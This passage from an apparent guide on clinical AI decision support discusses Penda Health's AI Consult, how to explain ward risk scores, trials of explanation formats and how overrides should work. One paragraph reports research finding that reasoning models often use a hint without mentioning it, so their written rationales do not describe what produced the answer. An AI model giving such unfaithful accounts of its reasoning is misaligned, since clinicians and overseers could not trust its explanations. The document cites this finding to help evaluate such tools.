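Software can run when a clinician asks for help or automatically when something happens in the record. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tried both with AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model to check visit notes. Its users are mainly clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then manage most patients themselves.

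The first version, launched in 2024, required clinicians to press a button and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, although use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. They used it mostly for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case looked familiar. Because a clinician who is wrong but confident has no reason to press the button, Obong’o and colleagues recommend exploring alternatives.

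Penda rebuilt the tool to run without the clinician asking. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda's staff first tried having it check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In the final version, the tool runs whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication.

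In testing, even this rule led to alerts about unfinished notes. If an alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing notes, the software treated dismissing it as leaving the notes field, so it checked the half-written notes and raised another alert. Penda's engineers stopped the cycle by excluding dismissals from the triggers.

Penda chose GPT-4o, now long superseded, partly because it answered quickly, which Penda considered more important than the better reasoning of slower models. When many clinicians began using the tool at once, it slowed down so much that its advice came too late. Penda's engineers then cut the average response time to less than three seconds. That is much slower than HL7's target of half a second, but clinicians can keep working while the software runs.

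The same reasoning suggests running the ward score when a nurse saves a set of observations, because she is probably still near the patient. Late laboratory results still need the separate channel described earlier, with a named person to receive the alert.

### When to interrupt

AI Consult shows one of three signals after each check. A green tick means the software found no concern. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged.

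Penda's first design had only the red pop-up, so it could not flag moderate problems without interrupting clinicians. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The tick solves a problem described earlier for the ward score, where a blank screen could mean either low risk or a failed connection.

The language model's written instructions define the thresholds between colours and include sample cases for each. Penda's staff used the instructions to make missing vital signs a red alert, but had to relax the rule on missing details in the patient's history because it triggered too many pop-ups. A hospital therefore needs to treat a change in the instructions' wording like a change in a numerical threshold.

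Independent physicians who later rated a sample of visits found diagnostic errors in 46% of those where the last signal about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. Treatment errors followed the same order, at 68%, 54% and 34%, so a clinician who took a green tick as approval of the treatment would have been wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, the rates were similar (29%, 33% and 31%), so the colour indicated almost nothing about quality.

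A yellow message can still matter if someone reads it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. After a yellow message drew her attention to his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to keep some warnings that are too weak for a pop-up.

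The ward score could use both of its possible thresholds in this way. For the 49 patients who score above 0.25, the system would interrupt the nurse with a message, since 61% of those alerts are correct. The 86 patients who score between 0.06 and 0.25 would be marked in the patient list instead, since only about 12% of them deteriorate. The charge nurse would need a set time to review these marks. Otherwise, the 10 marked patients who deteriorate would be no better off than if the ward used the higher threshold alone.

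### What AI Consult changed for clinicians and patients

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits from the two groups. For 5,666 of those visits, the notes were also rated by 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool.

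In the first month, Penda trained its clinicians but did little else to encourage use of the tool. It tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the final check of some part of the visit still produced a red alert. At the start this share was 35–40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so the alerts were changing little. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told clinicians how their own share compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

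The table shows how much lower the error rates were with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month | After active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

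In the second period, clinicians with the tool made about 7 fewer treatment errors and 5 to 6 fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits. The coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coaching. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

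Encouraging clinicians to clear red alerts could also reward automation bias, because the "left in red" measure counts it as a failure when a clinician rejects bad advice. In a later review of 1,000 red alerts, Kenyan family physicians judged the advice to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Most of the advice was therefore sound, but a hospital that ranks its staff on this measure should first exclude the alerts they were right to reject.

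That review was part of a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear benefit to patients.

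Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes when clinicians had the tool, but this may partly reflect fuller documentation rather than better care. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, and clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the red alerts that the physicians reviewed (see "Designing the override").

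In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks. In the trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, so clinicians' time is probably the larger expense.

### Whether the clinician judges first

An AI tool can give its answer before, during or after the clinician's own assessment. In imaging, a triage product gives its answer before the radiologist opens the scan, while a detection product can show its marks during the reading or after the radiologist has finished a first reading. Seeing the AI's answer first helps with urgent cases but gives the radiologist an expectation to confirm. Seeing it during the reading is quick, but nobody can tell afterwards what the radiologist would have found alone. Waiting until after the first reading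 preserves an independent opinion but requires the radiologist to look at the scan again.

"Cognitive forcing" features make people think before they accept an answer. The software may require a first answer from the user, impose a short delay, or hide its output until someone asks for it. Li and colleagues chose a mild form for the eye-scan tool described earlier, in which doctors right-click to show or hide coloured areas over the scan. The trainees consistently wanted to look at the scan alone first. In a study of 11 trainees, the coloured areas did not improve efficiency while they were on screen, but the trainees worked more efficiently after the guidance was removed. In a second study, with 8 trainees, the coloured areas and draft comments together raised correct diagnoses per minute by 40%. These studies varied the type of guidance but not when it appeared, so they are better evidence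 that trainees accept looking at the scan alone first than that doing so makes them more accurate.

Committing to an answer first does not reliably prevent people from following bad advice. The raters in the skin-cancer experiments by Tschandl and colleagues first made a diagnosis on their own, yet the altered outputs still misled them. The dermatologists in the later experiment tended to keep their own answers, even wrong ones. Recording a first answer may have made them more reluctant to change their minds, but that experiment cannot show whether it did.

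AI Consult lets clinicians make their own judgement first and adds little work, because it comments on a diagnosis that they have to write down anyway. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before it commented. The share of their visits where at least one part was red on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. A stricter design can leave the output unused. When clinicians had to ask for it in Penda's earlier version, most visits went ahead without it.

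A forced delay would be dangerous for an urgent ward alert, and the FDA already assumes that users have little time to review such recommendations. Instead, every nurse who enters observations could quickly record whether she is worried about the patient, before the software shows the score or any alert. If this takes five seconds, nurses on a ward with 25 patients and six sets of observations per patient per day would spend a total of about 12 minutes a day on it. An alert triggered by a late laboratory result would appear immediately, without this step.

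The hospital would then have both judgements for most patients. It could see how often nurses were worried about patients whom the score missed, and how often an alert flagged patients they weren't worried about. It should also check whether nurses start answering "not worried" by habit to reach the score faster. If they do, the question takes up their time without producing an independent judgement.

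## Deciding how the output is explained

A nurse alerted to a high ward score may want to know why it is high. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024) list three purposes for explaining an AI's output: understanding or debugging the model, supporting joint decisions by people and AI, and justifying a decision to the people it affects. They advise policymakers to specify the purpose of any explanation they require, because a single explanation may not serve all three.

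### What an explanation is for

Supporting a joint decision on the ward means letting the nurse check a score and showing her when the tool is unreliable. If the card gives a breathing rate of 26 as the main reason for the score, she can count the patient's breaths, and she may find that somebody typed 26 instead of 16. But a list of reasons rarely shows her when the tool is unreliable, because it looks much the same whether the model handles that kind of patient well or badly.

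Patients and families need a different kind of explanation from clinicians. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose patient asks why the computer thinks a spot on her lung is cancer. The radiologist has a probability of 87% and a heatmap, and neither answers the question. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. After the visit, a hospital can ask patients whether they can explain these points themselves. This would be a better test of the AI Act's right to explanation than a record that the patient received a leaflet.

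Developers use explanations to find faults, usually by looking for patterns across many patients. A clinician quoted in Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, recalled a model whose predictions relied on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense", because the hormone level only showed that a patient was taking a drug given to the very sick. The explanation was useful because someone with medical knowledge examined it before the model reached patients.

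### How software produces the reasons

Some models, such as short decision trees and points scores, need no separate explanation because they can display the exact rule that produced the result. For more complex models, developers add "post hoc" methods, which estimate afterwards what influenced the output. Researchers also distinguish local explanations of a single output from global explanations of the whole model.

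| Type | How the software produces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | Compares the model's output with and without each input | Hides how inputs worked together |
| Image heatmap | Estimates how much each part of the image affected the output | Shows where the model found something, but not what |
| Similar cases | Retrieves past patients or typical images that resemble this one | The model's idea of similarity may not match a clinician's |
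| Matched guideline criteria | Compares the patient's data with written rules | Explains the output only if those rules produced it |
| Overall performance | Compares past outputs with what happened to patients | Gives no reason for this patient's result |
| Written rationale | A language model generates text before or after its answer | The text may not describe what produced the answer |

The usual method for calculating feature contributions is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among players. Suppose the ward score used only breathing rate and blood oxygen, and averaged 0.05 over all patients. For one patient, the model's average output is 0.15 when the software fixes only the breathing rate and varies the oxygen level across typical values, 0.12 when it fixes only the oxygen level, and 0.34 when it fixes both.

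The breathing rate therefore adds 0.10 if the software includes it before oxygen (0.15 − 0.05) and 0.22 if it includes it after (0.34 − 0.12). SHAP takes the average, 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.13 for oxygen, and the parts add up to the score (0.05 + 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.34). But the breathing rate alone raises the score by only 0.10, and oxygen alone by only 0.07. The other 0.12 comes from their combination, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A nurse who sees only the two bars cannot tell that the combination contributed 0.12.

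Contributions also describe the model rather than the patient's body. The early sepsis model from the previous section used antibiotics as an input, so a SHAP chart could have listed "antibiotic ordered" as a reason for high risk. Stopping the antibiotic would lower the score but harm the patient. For the hospital's informatics team, though, the same entry would be useful evidence that the model was partly detecting physicians' existing concern.

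Heatmaps are similarly hard to interpret. Some techniques calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and others cover parts of the image and run the model again. Plass, Kargl and colleagues warn in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) that different techniques often produce different heatmaps for the same image. A pathologist who doesn't know which technique the software used cannot judge how much to trust the heatmap.

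Plass and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation by example. Prototypes are typical cases of the class the model predicted. Counterfactuals are cases similar to the current one for which the model gives a different output, such as a patient with a breathing rate of 18 whose ward score would stay below the threshold. Counterfactuals show what would change the score, but the nurse might misread them as treatment targets.

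Clinicians can check guideline criteria more easily because they already know the rules. If the hospital's protocol calls for a review when the breathing rate exceeds 24, the card can show that this patient meets that criterion. But the ward score's model did not use the protocol, so the card should label the matched criterion as a separate check. Otherwise a nurse might think the model had applied the protocol when it had responded to something else.

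### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

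Each participant saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heatmaps. Without AI, participants' accuracy was 73.0%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
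| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave much of the loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. On one patient's X-ray, its heatmap highlighted bones, which show signs of age, instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. They could have used the heatmap as a warning, but only if they knew what the colours meant, noticed that the highlighted area was irrelevant and concluded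 that the prediction was worthless.

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. Between April and September 2022, 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, mostly trainees, each read eight cases. After looking at the X-ray, they saw simulated advice, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw a box around the part of the image that supported the advice (a local explanation). The other saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own. Prinster and colleagues call this a global explanation, although it is also a form of explanation by similar case.

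| | Box on the X-ray | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was very low in both groups, and the difference between them was too small to support a conclusion, partly because there were few such cases. The boxes also led physicians to accept advice faster, whether or not it was correct. Prinster and colleagues call this reliance without verification. It saves time when the model is good, but it is also how automation bias would develop if the model were poor.

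Every participant saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than none. Radiologists prepared the advice and both kinds of explanation by hand, which probably made them clearer than a real model's would be. The boxes helped non-radiologists only when the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low.

Physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was and how confident they felt did not clearly differ between the two kinds of explanation. A hospital that asked its staff which display was more useful might therefore miss a large difference in how they behaved with each one.

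Later work on images has not found much more benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The heatmap may have added little because the surgeons always saw it last, after they had considered the prediction. The same review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the field has few good tests of its many explanation methods.

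Explanations can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, a system that charts a patient's risk over time, lists the most influential inputs and adds a recommendation from a language model. The 16 clinicians, who worked in kidney medicine and obstetrics, reported less mental effort and more confidence with AICare, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same. Sixteen people are too few to detect a small improvement in accuracy. Still, greater confidence alone is not a reason to buy an explanation feature, since a clinician who feels surer may check less.

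### Written reasons from a language model

The most encouraging recent result comes from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 had no AI, and the others saw output in one of three formats from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

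| Format | Radiologists | Accuracy compared with no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Gave the AI's diagnosis when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

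Step-by-step reasoning also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this when it is compared with the ranked list, whose top diagnosis radiologists often adopted even when it was wrong. But they don't show that it helped more than the plain diagnosis, because radiologists gave the wrong answer about equally often in both groups (30.4% and 30.6%).

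Radiologists do not seem to have used GPT-4's step-by-step explanations to judge its diagnoses, either. When the diagnosis was correct, they agreed with it in 90.8% of cases where the explanation was also correct and in 94.0% where the explanation contained errors. If errors in the explanation had led them to reject diagnoses, agreement should have been lower in the second group.

Part of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but found no significant advantage when they included only cases where the formats were all right or all wrong. The experiment is good evidence that format matters, but the groups were small and the reason for the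 improvement is uncertain. A hospital should not assume that longer reasoning will protect it from a model's mistakes.

Even a medically sound rationale may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers call a rationale that does "faithful". They can test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a note suggesting one of the options, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does and the rationale never mentions the hint, the rationale has left out something that determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it. The tests used general exam questions, so the results don't show how often this happens with clinical notes or with the newest models. But Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that unfaithful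 explanations do little to help verify a model's reasoning.

Using a separate language model to write the explanation makes the problem worse. If the company used one to turn the ward score's contributions into a sentence, the language model might write "high risk because of possible sepsis", although the score has no input for sepsis. The sentence would be a guess at how the score was produced. A clinician can check the facts in a rationale by following source links to the record, but the links cannot show that those facts led to the output.

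### Whether to rely on validation or on reasons

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods can help developers examine a model's general behaviour but cannot justify a decision about one patient. A heatmap over a lung, for instance, does not show which feature of that area mattered, so the clinician has to guess, and people tend to assume it was a sensible one. They recommended thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead of reliance on such explanations.

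Others reply that clinicians cannot judge an output if they cannot see the reasons for it. Plass and colleagues write that medical experts need to be able to retrace a machine's decision when errors could seriously harm patients, especially if they disagree with the decision. Zhu and colleagues argue that opaque systems leave clinicians liable for errors they cannot examine. The FDA's independent-review criterion is based on a similar idea.

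The experiments mostly support Ghassemi and colleagues about wrong advice. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that incorrect AI advice reduced clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) cites a prescribing experiment in which AI with explanations influenced doctors no more than AI alone.

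Many clinicians also show little interest in a model's inner workings. Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians. Nine saw little value in technical details, and only three asked without prompting for formal tools such as feature rankings. Eleven were concerned about the output, including its safety and benefit to patients. Some compared AI with deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which they use because it works even though nobody fully understands how.

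Validation is also limited because it measures average performance over many patients, so it cannot detect that somebody mistyped this patient's breathing rate. A model can also do well in validation for bad reasons, as the early sepsis model could. Showing the reasons for an output can expose both kinds of fault if the right person sees them. A nurse can recheck a breathing rate but would struggle to discover that a model depends on antibiotic orders across thousands of patients.

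The responsibility argument holds even if explanations do not improve accuracy, because it is about what hospitals may fairly ask of staff. It supports giving clinicians facts they can check and the freedom to disagree, but it doesn't justify counting an explanation as a safeguard when nobody has tested whether clinicians can use it to catch errors. Doing that could leave clinicians worse off, since a hospital might blame a nurse for missing a warning in a chart that few nurses could interpret.

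### What the MHRA's simulation concluded

The MHRA discussed these questions at a virtual workshop on 18 March 2025, part of its AI Airlock programme, which uses real products to explore regulatory problems. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion among people from the health service, industry, government and universities, and states that it is not formal policy. The MHRA calls the event a simulation, but participants discussed explanation methods and did not make diagnoses with them. The report therefore provides informed opinion but no measurements of whether any method works.

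Participants worked on OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts facts from the patient's record, and another matches them to treatments using national guidelines, clinical trials and other sources. In small groups, participants considered three ways of explaining the suggestions:

- **Written statements** describe in plain language how the system works. Participants wanted a standard template, perhaps endorsed by the MHRA, and more detail about who would read the statement and how.
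- **Model reasoning** sets out the steps from the patient's data to the suggestion. Participants found it a useful starting point and agreed that it must show which data sources are missing. They also warned that a record may omit a patient's preferences and social circumstances.
- **Numerical methods** such as SHAP rank the inputs. Participants doubted that statistical factors would always match clinical reasoning, and pointed out that these methods need explaining themselves.

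They agreed that developers, regulators, clinicians and patients need different explanations, and recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for each group. Some thought that too much detail could reduce users' confidence, while too little could lead to blind trust. They also recommended testing explanation tools carefully with the people who will use them, and the experiments support this recommendation best.

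The MHRA's document is less consistent about whether making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. It calls the trade-off a myth, because simpler models may perform just as well, but it also refers to a continuing tension between performance and explainability. Ankolekar treats the trade-off as real, and so do Raz and colleagues. The size of the trade-off probably depends on the task. Few simple models can interpret the millions of pixels in a scan, but a ward score based on vital signs and blood tests might lose little accuracy with a simpler design.

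A hospital can decide between a points score and the full model by asking the company to run both on the same patients before it buys. If both find 60% of deteriorating patients with about the same number of false alerts, the hospital should prefer the points score, because its explanation would be exact. If the full model finds many more, choosing the points score for its clearer explanation would leave more deteriorating patients without a warning.

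### What to show by default and what to show on request

MHRA's participants strongly supported a summary that users can open for more detail, and Plass and colleagues also favour explanations on demand. This keeps the initial text short. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain output. A radiologist may have time to read an explanation of that length for a difficult scan, but a nurse answering an alert usually doesn't.

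On-demand explanations reach only the people who ask for them. When Zhu and colleagues recorded how clinicians used AICare, senior clinicians explored the data more actively and challenged the system's reasoning, while junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it mainly to organise their analysis. If juniors are also more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, the clinicians who most need to check the system's suggestions would open the explanations least often. Source links and Penda's first version of AI Consult had the same weakness, because clinicians had to choose to use them.

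Showing everything by default carries the opposite risk, because an explanation can persuade clinicians to accept wrong advice. The boxes that Prinster and colleagues tested were quick to read, and physicians who saw them followed wrong advice faster. None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to see the same explanation automatically or only on request, so a hospital has to choose partly on practical grounds.

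For the ward score, the default card should show facts that a nurse can verify in about a minute and any reason to distrust the score for this patient. The full list of contributions, score history and validation results can go behind a link. Warnings may deserve the space more than reasons for the score do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) describes three experiments on an invented diagnostic task and concludes that warning people about AI errors makes them less likely to adopt an AI's bias. As with missing-data notices, the hospital should show prominent warnings only for the patients they apply to.

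### Explanation requirements for the ward score

A card that follows these rules might read: "34 in 100 such patients deteriorate within 24 h. Breathing rate 26, oxygen 91% (14:10). Recheck both now." This text is 105 characters long, so it fits in the summary field of a CDS Hooks card. If blood results are missing, a notice of this should take priority over the second reading.

The hospital also needs to know whether nurses use the reasons or merely feel reassured by them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test the hospital could adapt. Clinicians chose insulin doses alone, then with the AI's suggested dose, and then with an explanation as well. In 10 cases, the researchers had shuffled the explanation, assigning the wrong contributions to the patient's features. Experts checked that none of the shuffled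 explanations made clinical sense, and nobody told the clinicians about the change. If nurses in a simulation respond the same way to genuine and shuffled reasons, the reasons are not helping them check the score.

| Requirement | Job | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The card names the inputs that raised the score most, with their values and times | Check this output | In simulated cases with a mistyped value, more nurses remeasure it than with a card that gives no reasons |
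| Adding reasons does not make nurses follow more wrong alerts | Check this output | A wrong-advice test with and without the reasons (see "Writing the requirements and testing them before use") |
| Any generated sentence uses only inputs and values from the list of contributions | Check this output | Software compares every sentence with the list and blocks mismatches; staff read a sample |
| The card warns when the patient belongs to a group on which nobody has tested the model | Show when the tool is unreliable | Nurses who see the warning rely less on the score for those patients and no less for others |
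| A linked page gives the share of recent alerts on this ward that were correct | Show when the tool is unreliable | Nurses can estimate how many of the last 10 alerts were correct, and their estimates are close to the true figure |
| Staff have a short plain-language account of the score for patients and families | Justify a decision to the patient | Patients can say what the score led staff to do, how certain it was and what the alternatives were |
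| The record stores the contributions with every score, and clinicians review the overall pattern with the company | Find faults | Reviewers detect a fault that the company has planted in a test copy, such as heavy dependence on antibiotic orders |

If the reasons on the card fail the first two checks, the hospital should remove them and keep the warnings, the ward's own figures and the stored contributions. If the model itself often gives wrong alerts, the company must fix it or the hospital must stop using it, because no explanation in these experiments reliably made up for bad advice.

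## Designing the override

A clinician can override an AI system by dismissing, changing, rejecting, reversing or stopping its output or action. A "Dismiss" button allows only the first. The hospital needs to specify all five, because each affects the patient differently.

### Five kinds of override

| Act | What the software must do | Who may do it | What happens to the patient | What the record keeps |
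|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss an alert | Close the message in one step and leave the score visible | The nurse or physician looking after the patient | Observations continue on schedule, and a marked rise in the score triggers a new alert | The message as shown, the score, the user, the time and any reason |
| Edit a proposal | Open every field of the order or text for changes | Anyone allowed to place that order or sign that note | Gets the edited version | Both versions |
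| Reject it for an alternative | Accept a different plan without making the user complete the proposed one | Anyone allowed to order the alternative | Gets the alternative | The proposal, the alternative and any reason |
| Reverse an action | Cancel what has not happened yet, list what has, and alert the staff involved | The responsible clinician; any nurse may pause a harmful action | Staff check for effects of anything already done | The original action, with the reversal beside it |
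| Suspend the tool | Stop new outputs, hold pending orders and put a notice on every affected screen | A named person on each shift | The ward returns to its manual procedure | Start, end, reason and patients affected |

Dismissing an alert does not change the patient's risk. If a nurse closes the ward score's alert at 14:00, the record should show that she closed it, not that she reviewed the patient.

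Software cannot undo treatment that has already started, so reversing it also requires staff to act. Suppose a version of the tool orders intravenous fluid at 14:00, a nurse starts the drip at 14:10, and a physician cancels the order at 14:20 because the patient has heart failure. Cancelling the order does not stop the drip, so the software has to alert the nurse, and someone has to check how much fluid the patient received.

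The AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk system, but it does not specify who may do so overnight. Any nurse should be able to request a suspension, and the named person should have the authority to grant it without first contacting the company. During a suspension, the notice on the screens keeps nurses from taking the absence of alerts as a sign that patients are well.

### How much effort refusing should take

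If accepting a proposed order takes one click and refusing it takes five, a physician with mild doubts will probably accept it on a busy shift. But if physicians can dismiss every warning with one keystroke, they will soon dismiss the valid ones along with the rest.

Medication alerts provide the longest record of this problem. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 23 studies, found by searching the literature from 2000 to early 2019, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Assessors judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that clinicians are rightly rejecting poor alerts or missing good ones.

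O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, still found high override rates for drug interaction warnings and no consistent way of measuring alert fatigue. They warn that overrides without a clinical justification put patients at risk. Common remedies in the studies they reviewed were filtering alerts by severity and accounting for the patient's laboratory results. Both remedies change the alerts but not the effort needed to override them.

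In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the reviewed red alerts, although most of the advice was sound. Refusing it was not always a mistake, because safe advice may still be unhelpful, or impossible to follow if the clinic lacks the recommended drug.

At the ward score's lower threshold of 0.06, 95 of the 135 alerts per 1,000 patients are false. A nurse who judged every patient perfectly would therefore dismiss 70% of them. Making each dismissal 30 seconds longer would add 48 minutes of work per 1,000 patients and would mostly penalise correct decisions. Under the two-level design described earlier, only scores above 0.25 interrupt the nurse, and most of those alerts are correct. It makes more sense to ask a short question when a nurse dismisses one of these alerts. Nurses should not have to give a reason for ignoring a mark in the patient list.

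Accepting and refusing a recommendation should normally take the same number of steps. If one mistake would be much worse than the other, the more dangerous choice should take an extra step. For example, accepting a prepared order for a blood thinner may need one.

### Reason codes, comments and second signatures

Many systems ask clinicians why they overrode an alert. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) sort the reasons into 28 kinds under six headings: the advice does not apply to the patient, it came at a bad moment or to the wrong person, the evidence is doubtful, the action might do harm, the patient does not want it, or it is impractical. They suggest short labels such as "Already performed" and "Not my role", and recommend respectful wording because patients may read the reasons in their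 records.

Their list is a useful starting point, but they interviewed only four people about the wording, and health systems had not yet piloted the 28 kinds. The list also has no separate entry for a wrong input, such as a breathing rate of 26 that should be 16, and a nurse responding to the ward score needs that option.

Some of the experts they interviewed suspected that clinicians choose the first reason on the list when they think nobody will read the answer. Boxwala and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to weigh the value of collecting reasons against the burden, and possibly to leave them out where they serve no clear purpose. A reason is easiest to justify if it changes what happens next. For the ward score, a short list could work like this:

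| Reason | What follows |
|---|---|
| Reading is wrong | The software opens the entry for correction and recalculates the score |
| Already being treated | Repeat alerts stop for a set time unless the score rises |
| Not my patient | The alert goes to the nurse assigned to the patient |
| Seen, no concern | The next observations stay on schedule |
| Cannot go now | The alert goes to the charge nurse |
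| Care plan limits treatment | The software shows the plan, and a physician confirms that it is current |

An optional comment box lets clinicians give reasons that the list leaves out. If comments were compulsory, most would be just a full stop or "n/a". The comments help only if somebody reads them. If several nurses write that their patients are on dialysis, for example, the informatics team may learn that the score works badly for this group.

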